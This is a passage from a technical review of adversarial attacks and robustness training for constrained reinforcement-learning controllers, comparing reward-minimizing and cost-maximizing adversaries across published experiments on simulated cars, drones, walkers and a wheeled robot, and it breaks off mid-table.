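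Their explanation is that the maximum-reward search finds readings that would lead the agent to more rewarding actions, and the penalty trains the agent not to take those actions in response to those readings. The agent therefore stops exploring the behaviour it needs to learn. The maximum-cost search can cause the same problem because tempting policies are both unsafe and rewarding.

Training against a cost-maximizing attack also helped preserve reward in some tasks. Under a reward-minimizing attack in Ant-Run, the policy trained this way earned a reward of 548, compared with 498 for the policy without this training. In Drone-Run, however, it earned less, 211 compared with 265.

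### Each policy under the adversary it did not meet

The next table tests the two kinds of adversarially trained policy under both attacks.

| Task | Trained on max cost: max-cost attack | Trained on max cost: max-reward attack | Trained on max reward: max-reward attack | Trained on max reward: max-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
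| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Car-Circle | 1.4 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Policies trained against the maximum-cost attack stayed within the cost limit under that attack in all six tasks, but exceeded it under the maximum-reward attack in five. Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack exceeded the limit under the maximum-cost attack in only two tasks, and by less. Training against maximum reward gave better protection overall, although the standard deviations are large (22.1 for a mean cost of 11.2 in Drone-Circle) and the mean cost of 5.3 in Ant-Run is barely a violation. This fits the earlier suspicion that the PPO agents' cost critics were less accurate than their reward critics, since a more accurate critic would also produce a stronger attack to train against.

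These numbers bear on the guarantee in Liu and colleagues' Remark 1. Its first half is the claim that a policy that respects the cost limit $d$ under the maximum-cost attack respects it under every attack of the same size. If $M$ is the highest cost that any attack within $\varepsilon$ can cause, this means only that a policy with $M \le d$ is safe against those attacks, however it was trained.

The premise is that the tester knows $M$. The cost of any attack found by a search is at most $M$, so a violation proves the policy unsafe, but a policy that passes could still have an $M$ above the limit. In all six tasks, the policies trained against maximum cost had a higher cost under the maximum-reward attack than under the maximum-cost attack, though the difference in Car-Run is negligible. A true maximum-cost attack would produce at least as high a cost as any other attack, so the search had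 missed the maximum. The difference was even starker for the Drone-Run policy trained on random noise, whose cost was 0.04 under the maximum-cost search, 33.3 under the maximum-reward search, and 31.4 under AMAD, the version of MAD that attacks only in high-risk states. In 2026, Fan and colleagues also pushed Liu and colleagues' released adversarially trained policies over the limit, using a larger perturbation size.

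The second half of Remark 1 gives a weaker guarantee for the maximum-reward attack. If a policy respects the limit under the true maximum-reward attack, no attack of that size can make it earn more reward than the best permitted policy. That rules out tempting behaviour, but a policy with low reward can still be unsafe. In Drone-Circle, MAD reduced the reward of the drone trained against the maximum-reward attack from 358 to 315 and raised its cost to 12.3. Both rewards are well below the 707 that the unhardened drone earned within the limit.

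A guarantee requires an upper bound on $M$. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning* develops a certificate against perturbed inputs for agents that can access the true state during training.

### Hardening without attacking the agent

Adversarial training requires attacking the agent while it gathers experience, which is unacceptable for a real car. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes SAFER, which learns from experience collected without attacks. For each recorded state, the algorithm computes a target distribution over safe and rewarding actions. It then trains the policy network to produce those actions from both the true reading and the worst false one that the maximum-cost search finds.

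The same experiments retest the older methods on Car-Circle, Drone-Run and Ant-Run. SA-PPOL failed again, with costs between 59 and 72 under the maximum-cost attack. Its cost in Car-Circle was 71.6, compared with 126.3 in the first study, so the exact size of the earlier figure deserves little weight. PPO trained against the maximum-cost attack did better than in the first study, with costs of at most 1.5 under both attacks.

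Adversarial training failed when the learner was CVPO, which reuses old experience. In Car-Circle the agent got almost no reward, and in Drone-Run and Ant-Run it had costs of 38 and 79 without any attack. SAFER, which builds on CVPO, kept cost at or below 1.5 in all three tasks. Its reward was lower than the unhardened CVPO agent's by 13% in Car-Circle, 44% in Drone-Run and 28% in Ant-Run.

SAFER also limits how far the policy's response to a perturbed observation can differ from the previous policy's response to the true one, much like the SA-PPOL penalty. Removing this limit raised the average cost in Car-Circle from 0.14 to 23.5, so this kind of smoothing can contribute to safety when the rest of the training targets cost.

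### Perturbations that build up over time

Xu and colleagues test TCRL, which constrains an estimate of worst-case cost, on a ball and a car in the Run and Circle tasks. Their main attack is temporally coupled, so each perturbation must stay close to the previous one. They compare TCRL with an agent with no robustness training, a noise-trained agent and one trained against a maximum-cost attack, over ten random seeds. They leave out training against a maximum-reward attack, which had transferred better in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

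| Task | Coupled attack: no hardening | Coupled: noise | Coupled: trained on max cost | Coupled: TCRL | Max-cost attack: trained on max cost | Max-cost attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

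The paper's headline result is that TCRL reduces cost by up to "190.77 times". The figure comes from Car-Run, where the noise-trained agent had a cost of 34.52 and TCRL had 0.18, and $(34.52 - 0.18)/0.18$ is about 190.8. In the same test, TCRL's strongest competitor, the agent trained against maximum cost, had a cost of 0.36. The difference of 0.18 per episode is smaller than either method's standard deviation. The results for the ball are much stronger evidence, with costs of 3.8 against 25.3 and 1.6 against 29.3.

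Under the ordinary maximum-cost attack, TCRL did worse than maximum-cost training in all four tasks. Each method outperformed the other under the attack closest to its own training.

The coupled attack also mixes reward loss into its test of safety. It picks the action that minimizes predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost, with $\lambda$ below 1. In the example of the three winds, an adversary with those weights sends the harmless headwind. In Car-Circle, the unhardened car had a cost of 25.6 under the maximum-cost attack but only 2.7 under the coupled one. In Car-Run, TCRL's reward rose from 760 to 900 under an attack built largely to lower it. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to a defensive policy that gives up reward when nothing disturbs it, but the attack may also have been weak against that policy.

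TCRL's ablation comes close to testing whether reward-side defences protect the constraint. Besides its cost constraint, TCRL has two defences based on reward: one penalizes correlation between rewards at nearby steps, so that an attacker can't easily predict them, and the other limits sudden changes in the reward distribution. With only these reward defences, cost under the coupled attack was 17.5 in Ball-Circle, 27.6 in Ball-Run, 4.8 in Car-Circle and 20.5 in Car-Run. With only the cost constraint, cost was at most 2.7, and reward was 51 to 155 points lower than with the full method. The reward defences reduced cost in three tasks compared with no hardening, but most of the protection came from constraining cost.

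### A hybrid car

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) tested the same seven training methods on a simulated Toyota hybrid following a standard 10.93-kilometre test drive. The agent sees the battery's charge and the car's speed and sets the engine power. Its reward is the negative of the fuel burned, in grams, and its cost measures how far the charge goes outside a permitted band. The experiments used four random seeds and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.015, increased linearly during adversarial training.

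| Training | Fuel, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, max-cost attack | Cost, max-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 334 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Random noise | 345 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| SA-PPOL | 324 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 43.8 |
| SA-PPOL with maximum cost | 316 | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.3 |
| SA-PPOL with maximum reward | 1,114 | 201.2 | 202.2 | 203.2 |
| Against maximum cost | 342 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
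| Against maximum reward | 341 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Even without an attack, SA-PPOL had about eight times the cost of the unhardened agent. It also burned 10 grams less fuel because, like a tempting policy, it let the charge leave its allowed band. Yan and Sun nonetheless conclude that every method except SA-PPOL with maximum reward solved the problem. By their own cost measure, the other two SA-PPOL variants also failed to solve it.

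Hardening increased fuel use by only 2% to 3% here, and random noise worked about as well as training against maximum cost, perhaps because the observation has few components. If the worst false reading pushes every component to its limit in a particular direction, random noise gets all the directions right one time in four with two components, but only one time in 131,072 with the half-cheetah's 17.

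## What do experiments with forces and action disturbances show?

Results about false readings may not hold for pushes, which move the robot whatever action it chooses. In the most useful experiment with pushes, Li and colleagues trained an agent against two adversaries, one that lowers reward and one that lowers the safety margin. An agent trained only against the margin adversary also stayed safe when the reward adversary attacked it, but it earned less reward than the agent trained against both. Nobody seems to have tested whether a constrained agent trained only against reward loss stays safe when an adversary attacks safety.

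### Training against two adversaries at once

DRAC, the method of Li and colleagues, has one critic for reward and one for the lowest future margin, and trains an adversary to lower each. At every simulated step, the algorithm picks one of the two adversaries at random to disturb the agent. The task policy learns to choose the action $u$ in state $x$ that makes

$$Q_r(x, u, a_r) + \lambda(x)\, Q_h(x, u, a_h)$$

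as large as possible, where $a_r$ is the reward adversary's disturbance and $a_h$ is the margin adversary's. Each critic thus judges the same action against its own worst disturbance.

A neural network outputs the multiplier $\lambda(x)$, which can differ from state to state. In states where the safety policy can still keep the agent safe, $\lambda$ should rise if the predicted margin of the task policy's action is negative and fall if it is positive. In all other states, training moves $\lambda$ towards a large fixed maximum, so that the agent's objective depends almost only on the margin. The pseudocode has the wrong sign for this update and would move $\lambda$ in the opposite direction in both cases. The published results suggest that the actual code is correct.

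Li and colleagues used three simulated tasks:

| Task | Goal | Safety constraint | Agent's control | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push a cart to a target quickly | Pole within 0.2 radians of vertical | One force, −1 to 1 | One force, −0.5 to 0.5 |
| RacingCar | Follow the edge of a marked region quickly and accurately | Car between two boundaries | Two inputs, −1 to 1 | Two inputs, −0.25 to 0.25 |
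| Walker2D | Walk far with little effort | Torso within 0.25 radians of upright, height 1.0 to 1.8 | Six joint torques | Six force components on the torso and feet |

The adversary can push the cart half as hard as the agent can. Li and colleagues don't give the size of the forces on the walker.

The experimenters chose not to end training episodes at a violation. Ending an episode early takes away future reward, which would teach even a purely reward-seeking agent some caution. The experiment could then no longer separate the effect of the safety method from the effect of the early endings.

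### Five baselines and three tests

All five baselines build on soft actor-critic (SAC). Two have no safety mechanism, so Li and colleagues gave them a bonus for every step without a violation. SAC-Rew is ordinary SAC with this bonus, and RSAC-Rew adds the reward-minimizing adversary of Pinto and colleagues. Two others have a constraint but train without an adversary. SAC-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier, and RAC uses a margin critic that does not account for disturbances. The fifth, SAC-RIS, is DRAC without the reward adversary.

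Sorting the methods by how they treat safety and which adversary they train against gives this table:

| | No adversary | Reward adversary | Margin adversary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for safe steps | SAC-Rew | RSAC-Rew | – | – |
| Constraint | SAC-Lag, RAC | – | SAC-RIS | DRAC |

Li and colleagues then tested each policy with no disturbance, with DRAC's margin adversary and with DRAC's reward adversary. They report reward and constraint violation as training curves over five random seeds, without a table of numbers.

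Only SAC-RIS and DRAC stayed safe in all three conditions. SAC-Rew and RSAC-Rew committed many violations even without disturbances. SAC-Lag and RAC were safe without disturbances but not under attack. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, and it also earned more than SAC-Lag and RAC when there was no adversary.

RAC's failure shows why a margin critic needs an adversary. RAC learns which states are safe without disturbances, so it would judge the car safe at 60 metres from the wall, even though the car can stop in time from there only if nothing weakens its brakes.

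### What the asymmetry proves

Part of the result for SAC-RIS follows from definitions. If no disturbance within the bound can push the lowest margin below zero, neither can the reward adversary's, because they obey the same bound. The converse isn't guaranteed. As the example of the three winds showed, another disturbance within the bound may push the margin below zero even when the reward adversary's don't. The experiment adds evidence that imperfect learned networks can get close enough to the theory in three tasks, one with 17 state variables.

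It doesn't show that training against reward loss fails to protect a constraint. The only baseline that trained solely against the reward adversary was RSAC-Rew, which has a bonus instead of a constraint. Since episodes don't end early, a bonus of $b$ per safe step over $T$ steps, $C$ of them unsafe, adds up to

$$b\,(T - C) = bT - bC.$$

The term $bT$ is the same for every policy, so the bonus amounts to a fixed penalty of $b$ for each unsafe step. RSAC-Rew broke the constraint even without an adversary, which suggests that $b$ was too small to make the agent safe. Its violations under attack therefore give no information about its adversary's objective.

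That objective is also unclear. If the adversary received the negative of the agent's reward including the bonus, it gained $b$ for each unsafe step and so was partly cost-maximizing.

A second weakness is that Li and colleagues tested the policies against adversaries from DRAC's own training instead of training new ones against each policy. An adversary that learned to exploit DRAC may miss the weak points of SAC-Lag, so the baselines' violations are probably lower than they could be. DRAC, meanwhile, had already trained against these adversaries. The margin adversary also learns against the safety policy, so a new adversary trained against DRAC's task policy might cause violations that these tests didn't. Hsu and colleagues compared their learned disturbances with an exact solution and found that the learned ones missed some violations.

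In one exception to the pattern from false readings, the reward adversary in Li and colleagues' tests compromised the safety of SAC-Lag and RAC, whereas a reward-minimizing attack on observations left the cost within the limit in four of Liu and colleagues' tasks. A likely reason for the exception, at least for the walker, is that toppling the robot is a good way to lower its reward, because it then stops covering distance. Such tasks make a reward-minimizing adversary look like a better safety test than it would be for a car with a speed limit.

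### Disturbed actions: the tests of AdvEx-RL

AdvEx-RL overrides a task policy when a critic learned from a cost-maximizing adversary predicts danger. Rahman and colleagues tested it on Safety Gym and on three navigation tasks (Maze, Navigation 1 and Navigation 2), in which the agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, walls or boundaries. They compared it with seven baselines: SAC with no safety measures, five methods that build a penalty, a constraint or risk sensitivity into training, and Recovery RL, which has a separate recovery policy that learns from recorded violations.

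The researchers disturbed the agents' actions at increasing rates, either randomly or with an attack they call alternative adversarial action. Each result averages 100 episodes. They also tested Navigation 1 with ten times the variation in dynamics used in training.

The baselines were safe without perturbation, but most got worse as the perturbation rate rose, more so under the adversarial attack than under random noise. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75% throughout. Recovery RL came second, particularly at high rates. Ordinary SAC also did reasonably well, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the natural robustness of its training method.

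The safety score is 100% for an episode without a violation, and otherwise the share of the maximum episode length that the agent completed before the violation. An agent that hits a wall at step 75 of 100 in every episode scores 75%, the same as one that finishes three of every four episodes safely and crashes at the start of the fourth, although the first agent crashes four times as often. An agent that never moves may score 100%, so Rahman and colleagues also report the score multiplied by the agent's progress towards the goal. AdvEx-RL stayed above 80% on this second measure.

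It isn't clear whether the adversarial attack was meant to minimize reward or maximize cost. Rahman and colleagues credit the attack to Tessler, Efroni and Mannor's 2019 work on action-robust reinforcement learning and leave the details to an appendix. In that work, the adversary tries to lower the agent's reward, either by replacing the agent's action with probability $\alpha$ or by blending its own action $w$ with the agent's action $a$, so that the environment carries out $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha w$. Rahman and colleagues may have kept that objective, but they had also trained a cost-maximizing policy for AdvEx-RL and could have used it instead.

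The meaning of the result depends on the attack's objective. A reward-minimizing attack on these tasks mostly has to keep the robot away from its goal, and the robot may or may not hit a wall on the way. A cost-maximizing attack by AdvEx-RL's own adversary would be a harsher test for the baselines and an unusually favourable one for AdvEx-RL, whose alarm and rescue policy both come from that adversary. The experiment shows that AdvEx-RL resists disturbed actions better than the baselines, but it can't be used to compare objectives because the attack's objective is unknown.

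Some of AdvEx-RL's advantage could also come from the order in which the perturbation and the shield act. The shield checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous. If this check happens after the perturbation, the shield can replace the adversary's action, which a method without a shield can't do. That would be consistent with Recovery RL finishing second, since it also switches to a separate policy when it predicts danger. In another test, Rahman and colleagues raised the attack rate to 100%. If the adversary replaced every action at that rate and nothing corrected it afterwards, all the methods would behave identically.

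### When a fall is already part of the return

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained controllers against adversarial forces on a task with no separate safety signal. The controller balances two linked poles on a cart. Its loss at each step grows with the squares of the pole angles, the cart's distance from the centre and the action. If the tip of the upper pole drops to a height of 1 metre, the episode ends with an additional loss of 10. As in their earlier work on drones, this loss is a negated reward, so the adversary minimizes reward.

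The adversary has a reason to cause falls because each one brings a loss of 10, but maximizing loss isn't exactly the same as causing safety failures. If one pole leans by about 26 degrees without falling, it adds a loss of 0.2 per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, 69 such steps add up to a loss of 10. An adversary that can keep the pole leaning that far for longer may gain more by not letting it fall.

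Their method, CoDRA, addresses another problem, which is that an unrestrained adversary pushes too hard for the controller to learn anything. CoDRA's adversary maximizes the controller's total loss divided by the total squared force. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the loss more than quadruples. The controller's objective doesn't change.

Lee and Lee compared CoDRA with ordinary training, randomized masses, the method of Pinto and colleagues, both kinds of action disturbance from Tessler and colleagues, and a random force. They trained each with 20 random seeds. The tests removed the learned adversaries and applied a constant sideways force instead, with these results for the double pendulum:

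| Test force | CoDRA: loss | Best baseline: loss | CoDRA: episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (Pinto and colleagues) | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (Pinto and colleagues) | 78% |

At a force of 4, the baselines other than the random force fell in 54% to 100% of episodes. The training adversary could push with a force of up to 5, so the force in the last row is outside its range. The gap in loss in that row is barely larger than chance would explain.

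Lowering the loss and preventing falls went together here, as one would expect when a fall adds a lot to the loss. Up to a force of 2, training with a random force also gave a lower loss than training with the unrestrained adversary of Pinto and colleagues. Training against an adversary with a sensible objective can thus work less well than training with noise if nothing regulates the adversary's strength. The comparison isn't quite even, since the random force came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 and exceeded the adversary's limit of 5 on about one step in ten.

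CoDRA had no advantage on a task with a single pole, no early ending and no penalty for falling. Without any force, its loss was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for the method of Pinto and colleagues. At a force of 6, the losses were 34.1, 28.8 and 28.5, respectively. This doesn't prove that the penalty caused CoDRA's success on the double pendulum, which is also much harder to balance. Lee and Lee leave the reason for future work.

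None of these controllers has a separate limit on safety violations, and the test force isn't chosen to cause harm. The study therefore supports using a reward-minimizing adversary only for tasks where danger already lowers the reward.

### The comparison that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a learner with a cost limit against a reward-minimizing adversary that applies forces or alters actions, then frozen the policy and trained a new adversary to maximize its cost. Several studies come close to this design.

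The closest is the October 2026 paper *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Its method, JointSAC, gives the agent and the adversary one value that combines reward and safety. With $h$ for the safety margin and $Q_h$ for the critic that predicts its lowest future value, the joint value of an action and a disturbance is

$$Q = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\, h\} + \gamma \min\{r + V(s'),\; Q_h\},$$

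where $V(s')$ is the expected joint value of the next state when both sides play their best moves. This is roughly the smaller of the total future reward and the lowest future margin.

Taking the smaller number avoids the weighting problem of $R - \lambda C$. Suppose one disturbance leaves a reward of 60 and a margin value of 200, and another leaves a reward of 110 and a margin value of −10. The joint values are about 60 and −10, so the adversary picks the second, which causes a violation. If rewards are never negative, as the paper's theory assumes, the adversary always prefers a disturbance that forces a violation to one that only lowers reward. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight between the two signals, but does have to scale the margin up so that the reward is the smaller number in safe states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest reward of 1 per step and a smallest safe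 margin value of 0.1, the theorem requires a scale of about 1,000. According to the paper, large scales can make training numerically unstable.

However, the critic $Q_h$ predicts the margin under the disturbances that the joint adversary will choose later, not under the most dangerous ones. If that adversary has settled on the headwind, a single gust from behind may look harmless, even if a long series of such gusts would cause a violation. The proof rules this out by assuming that the critic's value is already negative whenever the agent's action and some disturbance lead out of the robust invariant set.

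The experiments cover 11 simulated tasks with disturbances, including eight with a speed limit. The paper reports five training seeds per method, with 300 test runs each. JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03. The baselines include three constrained learners with a cost limit of zero: PPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and PCPO, which corrects each policy update to satisfy the constraint. PPO-Lag had a cost above zero in all 11 tasks, and SAC-Lag and PCPO did in nine each.

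Some of these averages come from very few runs. On one half-cheetah task, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 152.9 with a standard deviation of 341. Five seeds would give almost exactly these numbers if one had a cost of about 764 and the other four were near zero.

These baselines are constrained agents that face disturbances, so the study comes close to the missing comparison. But the main text doesn't give the objective of any adversary the baselines trained against. It describes the disturbance in the environment as intended either to break the constraints or to stop the agent from making progress, and the results don't separate the two kinds of attack.

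The other candidates lack a different piece:

- The policy that Ganguly and colleagues trained against reward loss had no constraint.
- In *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024), an agent trains under random or adversarial noise on its actions and later guides a second agent in a new environment. The reward is revealed only in that second environment, so the adversary in the first one apparently had no task reward to minimize.
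- Mankowitz and colleagues did train constrained agents with protection for the reward alone, which hardly changed how far the cost exceeded the limit. However, they altered the physics of the simulator instead of applying forces, and no adversary chose the test conditions to raise cost.

The result of Mankowitz and colleagues is the best available hint that a constrained agent trained only against reward loss would remain unsafe. One reason to expect this is that the agent only has to respect its cost limit under the disturbances it meets in training. For example, a car trained only in headwinds never gets close to the speed limit, so it has no reason to learn to brake in a tailwind.

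A counterargument is that pushes of any kind may teach an agent to recover its balance. Li and colleagues' reward adversary caused violations in agents that had never trained against disturbances, so a constrained agent trained against that adversary would have experienced some of those violations and learned to avoid them.

Which argument is right probably depends on the task. An experiment should therefore include both a robot that must stay upright and one with a speed limit, and it should train a new adversary for each objective against every finished policy.

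## When does a cost-maximizing adversary miss violations?

An adversary that truly maximized total cost would cause a violation of the cost limit whenever a perturbation of the allowed size could cause one. The adversaries in the experiments only approximate that maximum. They follow a learned cost critic, which may give them little guidance when the agent is well trained, and they are not rewarded for harm that the cost signal leaves out. The main evidence comes from the 2026 study by Fan and colleagues of attacks learned from demonstrations, an earlier version of which was titled *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

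### Critics with little to learn from

A good safe policy rarely breaks a constraint, so its experience contains few examples of cost. On the Car-Run task, Fan and colleagues found a positive cost on only 0.04% to 0.06% of held-out steps, or about one step in 2,000. If a critic learned from such data in batches of 300 steps, the batch size that Liu and colleagues use, about 86% of the batches would contain no step with a positive cost.

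*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes the same problem in tasks where cost appears only at a final failure, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for earlier states. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a milder form in navigation tasks, where the cost is 1 only when the robot touches a hazard, so most training updates carry little information about near misses.

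If the critic predicts the same cost for every reading, the attack's search has no direction to follow and leaves the true reading unchanged. The experimenter then measures the undisturbed cost and may conclude that the policy is robust. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) describes another way a critic can be uninformative. If a designer trains a learned simulator without a cost prediction, its internal summary of the situation may not retain anything about cost, so a cost critic that works from this summary may lack the information it needs.

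A flat critic may be wrong because it was trained on too little data. The remedy is to train a better one, as Zhang and colleagues did for their attack on the humanoid's reward. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) also recommends training a new critic, using data collected by running the policy under attack.

But a flat critic may also be accurate. The car in the middle of a wide road, for example, can recover from any single false reading. More data won't help in such cases. The search needs a critic that estimates cost under a continuing attack, as the worst-case operator in Liu and colleagues' proofs does, or an adversary that learns over whole episodes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* shows how large the difference can be for reward. In two running tasks, a strong critic-based attack stopped the robot, leaving it with less than a tenth of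 its normal reward. A learned adversary made the robot run backwards, and its reward became strongly negative.

Errors in the critic's scale matter less, because doubling every predicted cost doesn't change which reading has the highest predicted cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as a key reason constrained agents violate their limits during training. If the underestimate is worst in dangerous states the agent has rarely visited, it would also steer an attack away from those states.

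The critic is not always flat when the undisturbed cost is zero. The Drone-Run policies of Liu and colleagues had no cost without an attack, but the maximum-cost search raised their cost to 79 in 100-step episodes. Their action critics learn from a replay buffer that probably includes violations from early in training.

A denser cost signal might help the adversary find violations. The redistribution method spreads the cost of a failure over the steps that led to it. With perfect predictions, each step's share equals how much that step raised the probability of an eventual violation. The total cost and the best policy stay the same. The paper uses this signal to train safe agents, and an adversary could use it too. A cost based on distance to the danger would also work, but *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) avoids such costs because they depend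 on knowledge of the task and can be impractical in complex tasks.

### Fifteen simulated conditions

Fan and colleagues attacked policies in five simulated tasks: the car and drone versions of Run and Circle, and a driving task in the simulator MetaDrive, where each step above 10 kilometres per hour has a cost of 1. They used three perturbation sizes per task, for 15 conditions in total. Their adversary tries to raise a constraint value inferred from 20 recorded safe episodes. It therefore has a safety objective, but no access to the true cost signal or to the victim's policy network and critics.

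| Task | Cost with no attack | Cost at the smallest size | Cost at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Car-Circle | 1.1 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| Car-Run | 0.1 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 8.7 | 256.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.2 | 27.2 | 54.8 |

This attack caused more cost than both the maximum-cost and the maximum-reward search in 7 of the 15 conditions, including all three on MetaDrive, even though those two critic searches had the advantage of access to the victim's policy and critics. In those seven conditions, the maximum-cost search therefore missed perturbations of the same size that would have caused more cost, unless some of the differences in the averages are due to chance.

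In the other eight conditions, at least one critic search matched or beat the inferred constraint, so the inferred constraint isn't a better objective in general. It also did worse than random noise in three conditions: Car-Run at a size of 0.05 and Drone-Run at the two smaller sizes. The critic searches might have done better with more updates, since Fan and colleagues ran them for 60, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed up to 200. But Liu and colleagues report that the search converges within a few steps, so this may have made little difference.

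An ablation suggests that the content of the objective mattered. Fan and colleagues replaced the inferred constraint with constraints trained on shuffled labels, which have the same form but no information about safety. In this test, the search could use the victim's policy network. At a perturbation size of 0.10, the average cost on Car-Circle was 100.7 with the inferred constraint, 52.8 with the shuffled ones and 39.1 with random noise. On Drone-Run the costs were 267.1, 83.9 and 128.8, so optimizing a meaningless objective did worse there than random noise. The ablation doesn't include the cost critic, so it can't show how much better the inferred constraint would do than the critic if both had the same access to the victim.

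### A robot that left the track

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, in segments of 300 steps. Its policy came from Lagrangian PPO, with a 5% limit on the share of steps above a set speed. The cost in this experiment is the share of steps on which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus the share it never drove because it had left the track.

| Attack at a size of 0.1 | Exits from the track | Average cost |
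|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Maximum cost, with the victim's cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Largest action change, without access to the victim's network | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Inferred constraint, without access to the victim's network | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Largest action change, with the victim's network | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Inferred constraint, with the victim's network | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

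The maximum-cost attack had access to the victim's critic but still did far worse than the attack with the inferred constraint. Fan and colleagues report that the critic was nearly flat within the allowed range and that following it mainly reduced the throttle.

This failure comes partly from the attack's use of a state critic, which predicts future cost from the state alone. The attack used one because the robot's policy had no action critic for cost. Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out that a state critic is unsuitable for attacks on observations. It estimates how dangerous the false reading would be if it were true, but the attacker needs to estimate how dangerous the agent's response to that reading would be in the true state.

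A state critic makes the attack backfire on the car that sets its acceleration to 9 minus its speed reading. The speed limit is 10, so the critic predicts a higher cost at a speed of 9.5 than at 8.5. The attack therefore shows the car a reading of 9.5, and the car brakes. An attack with an action critic would pick 8.5, which makes the car accelerate. A careful policy acts more cautiously when a reading looks dangerous, which would explain the reduced throttle. The robot experiment is therefore weak evidence against the cost-maximizing objective, and better evidence that a poor implementation can make a fragile policy look safe.

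Another problem with the count of exits is that the policy's cost limit covered speed, whereas leaving the track was penalized in its reward. If the cost critic learned only the speed violations, the maximum-cost attack was not optimized to drive the robot off the track. A reward-minimizing adversary would have had an incentive to do so, because leaving the track reduces the reward by 10, while a step of normal driving adds at most 1. Fan and colleagues didn't test a reward-minimizing adversary on the robot.

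The last two rows of the table also weaken the case for any particular safety objective. With access to the victim's network, an attack that simply changed the robot's actions as much as possible sent it off the track every time, as did the attack using the inferred constraint. On a narrow track, almost any large steering disturbance may be enough. Each attack was run only five times, and the runs came from four sessions on two days.

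### When ending the episode lowers the cost

When Fan and colleagues raised the perturbation size in Drone-Circle from 0.01 to 0.20, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, so the drone spent almost three times as large a share of its flight outside the permitted region. The share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At 0.264 per step, an episode that ends before about step 103 has a lower total cost than the 27.2 measured at the smallest perturbation size.

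The total cost rose and then fell. It was 54.8 at a perturbation size of 0.05 and 43.2 at 0.10. The true maximum can't fall as the bound grows, because a larger bound still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The attack at 0.10 was therefore no longer close to the maximum. Like the critic searches, it chooses each false reading without considering later attacks, so it can crash the drone and lose the cost it could have caused afterward.

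An adversary that properly maximized total cost would have the opposite fault, since it would have a reason to prevent crashes. On MetaDrive, leaving the road and colliding both end the episode, and neither adds any cost. Suppose a car is speeding at step 100 of an episode that can last 1,001 steps. If it keeps speeding, its total cost can rise by about 900 more, but if it crashes, the total stops rising. The adversary would therefore keep the car on the road and out of collisions, although most people would consider a crash worse than speeding.

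A designer can fix this by charging for the crash. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a largest cost of 1 per step, an unbroken series of violations from now on has a total discounted cost of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If a crash has this cost, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, the adversary never loses anything by causing one. The score in the robot experiment similarly counts every step after the robot leaves the track as a violation. A robot that leaves at step 93 gets a cost of 69% from the 207 undriven steps alone.

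Early endings can also make an agent look safer than it is when there is no adversary. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares constrained learners on a hopping robot with a speed limit, where a fall ends the episode. Early in training, a Lagrangian learner had a lower cost per episode than a learner that uses a barrier function instead of a multiplier, but the Lagrangian learner's episodes were also much shorter. Eckel et al. warn that an agent may learn to end its episodes early, which keeps its total cost low without making it safe.

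### Retesting the hardened policies

Liu and colleagues released the policies they had hardened against attacks, and Fan and colleagues attacked those policies using the inferred constraint. Each entry in the table is the average cost of one trained policy over 50 episodes at a perturbation size of 0.10.

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
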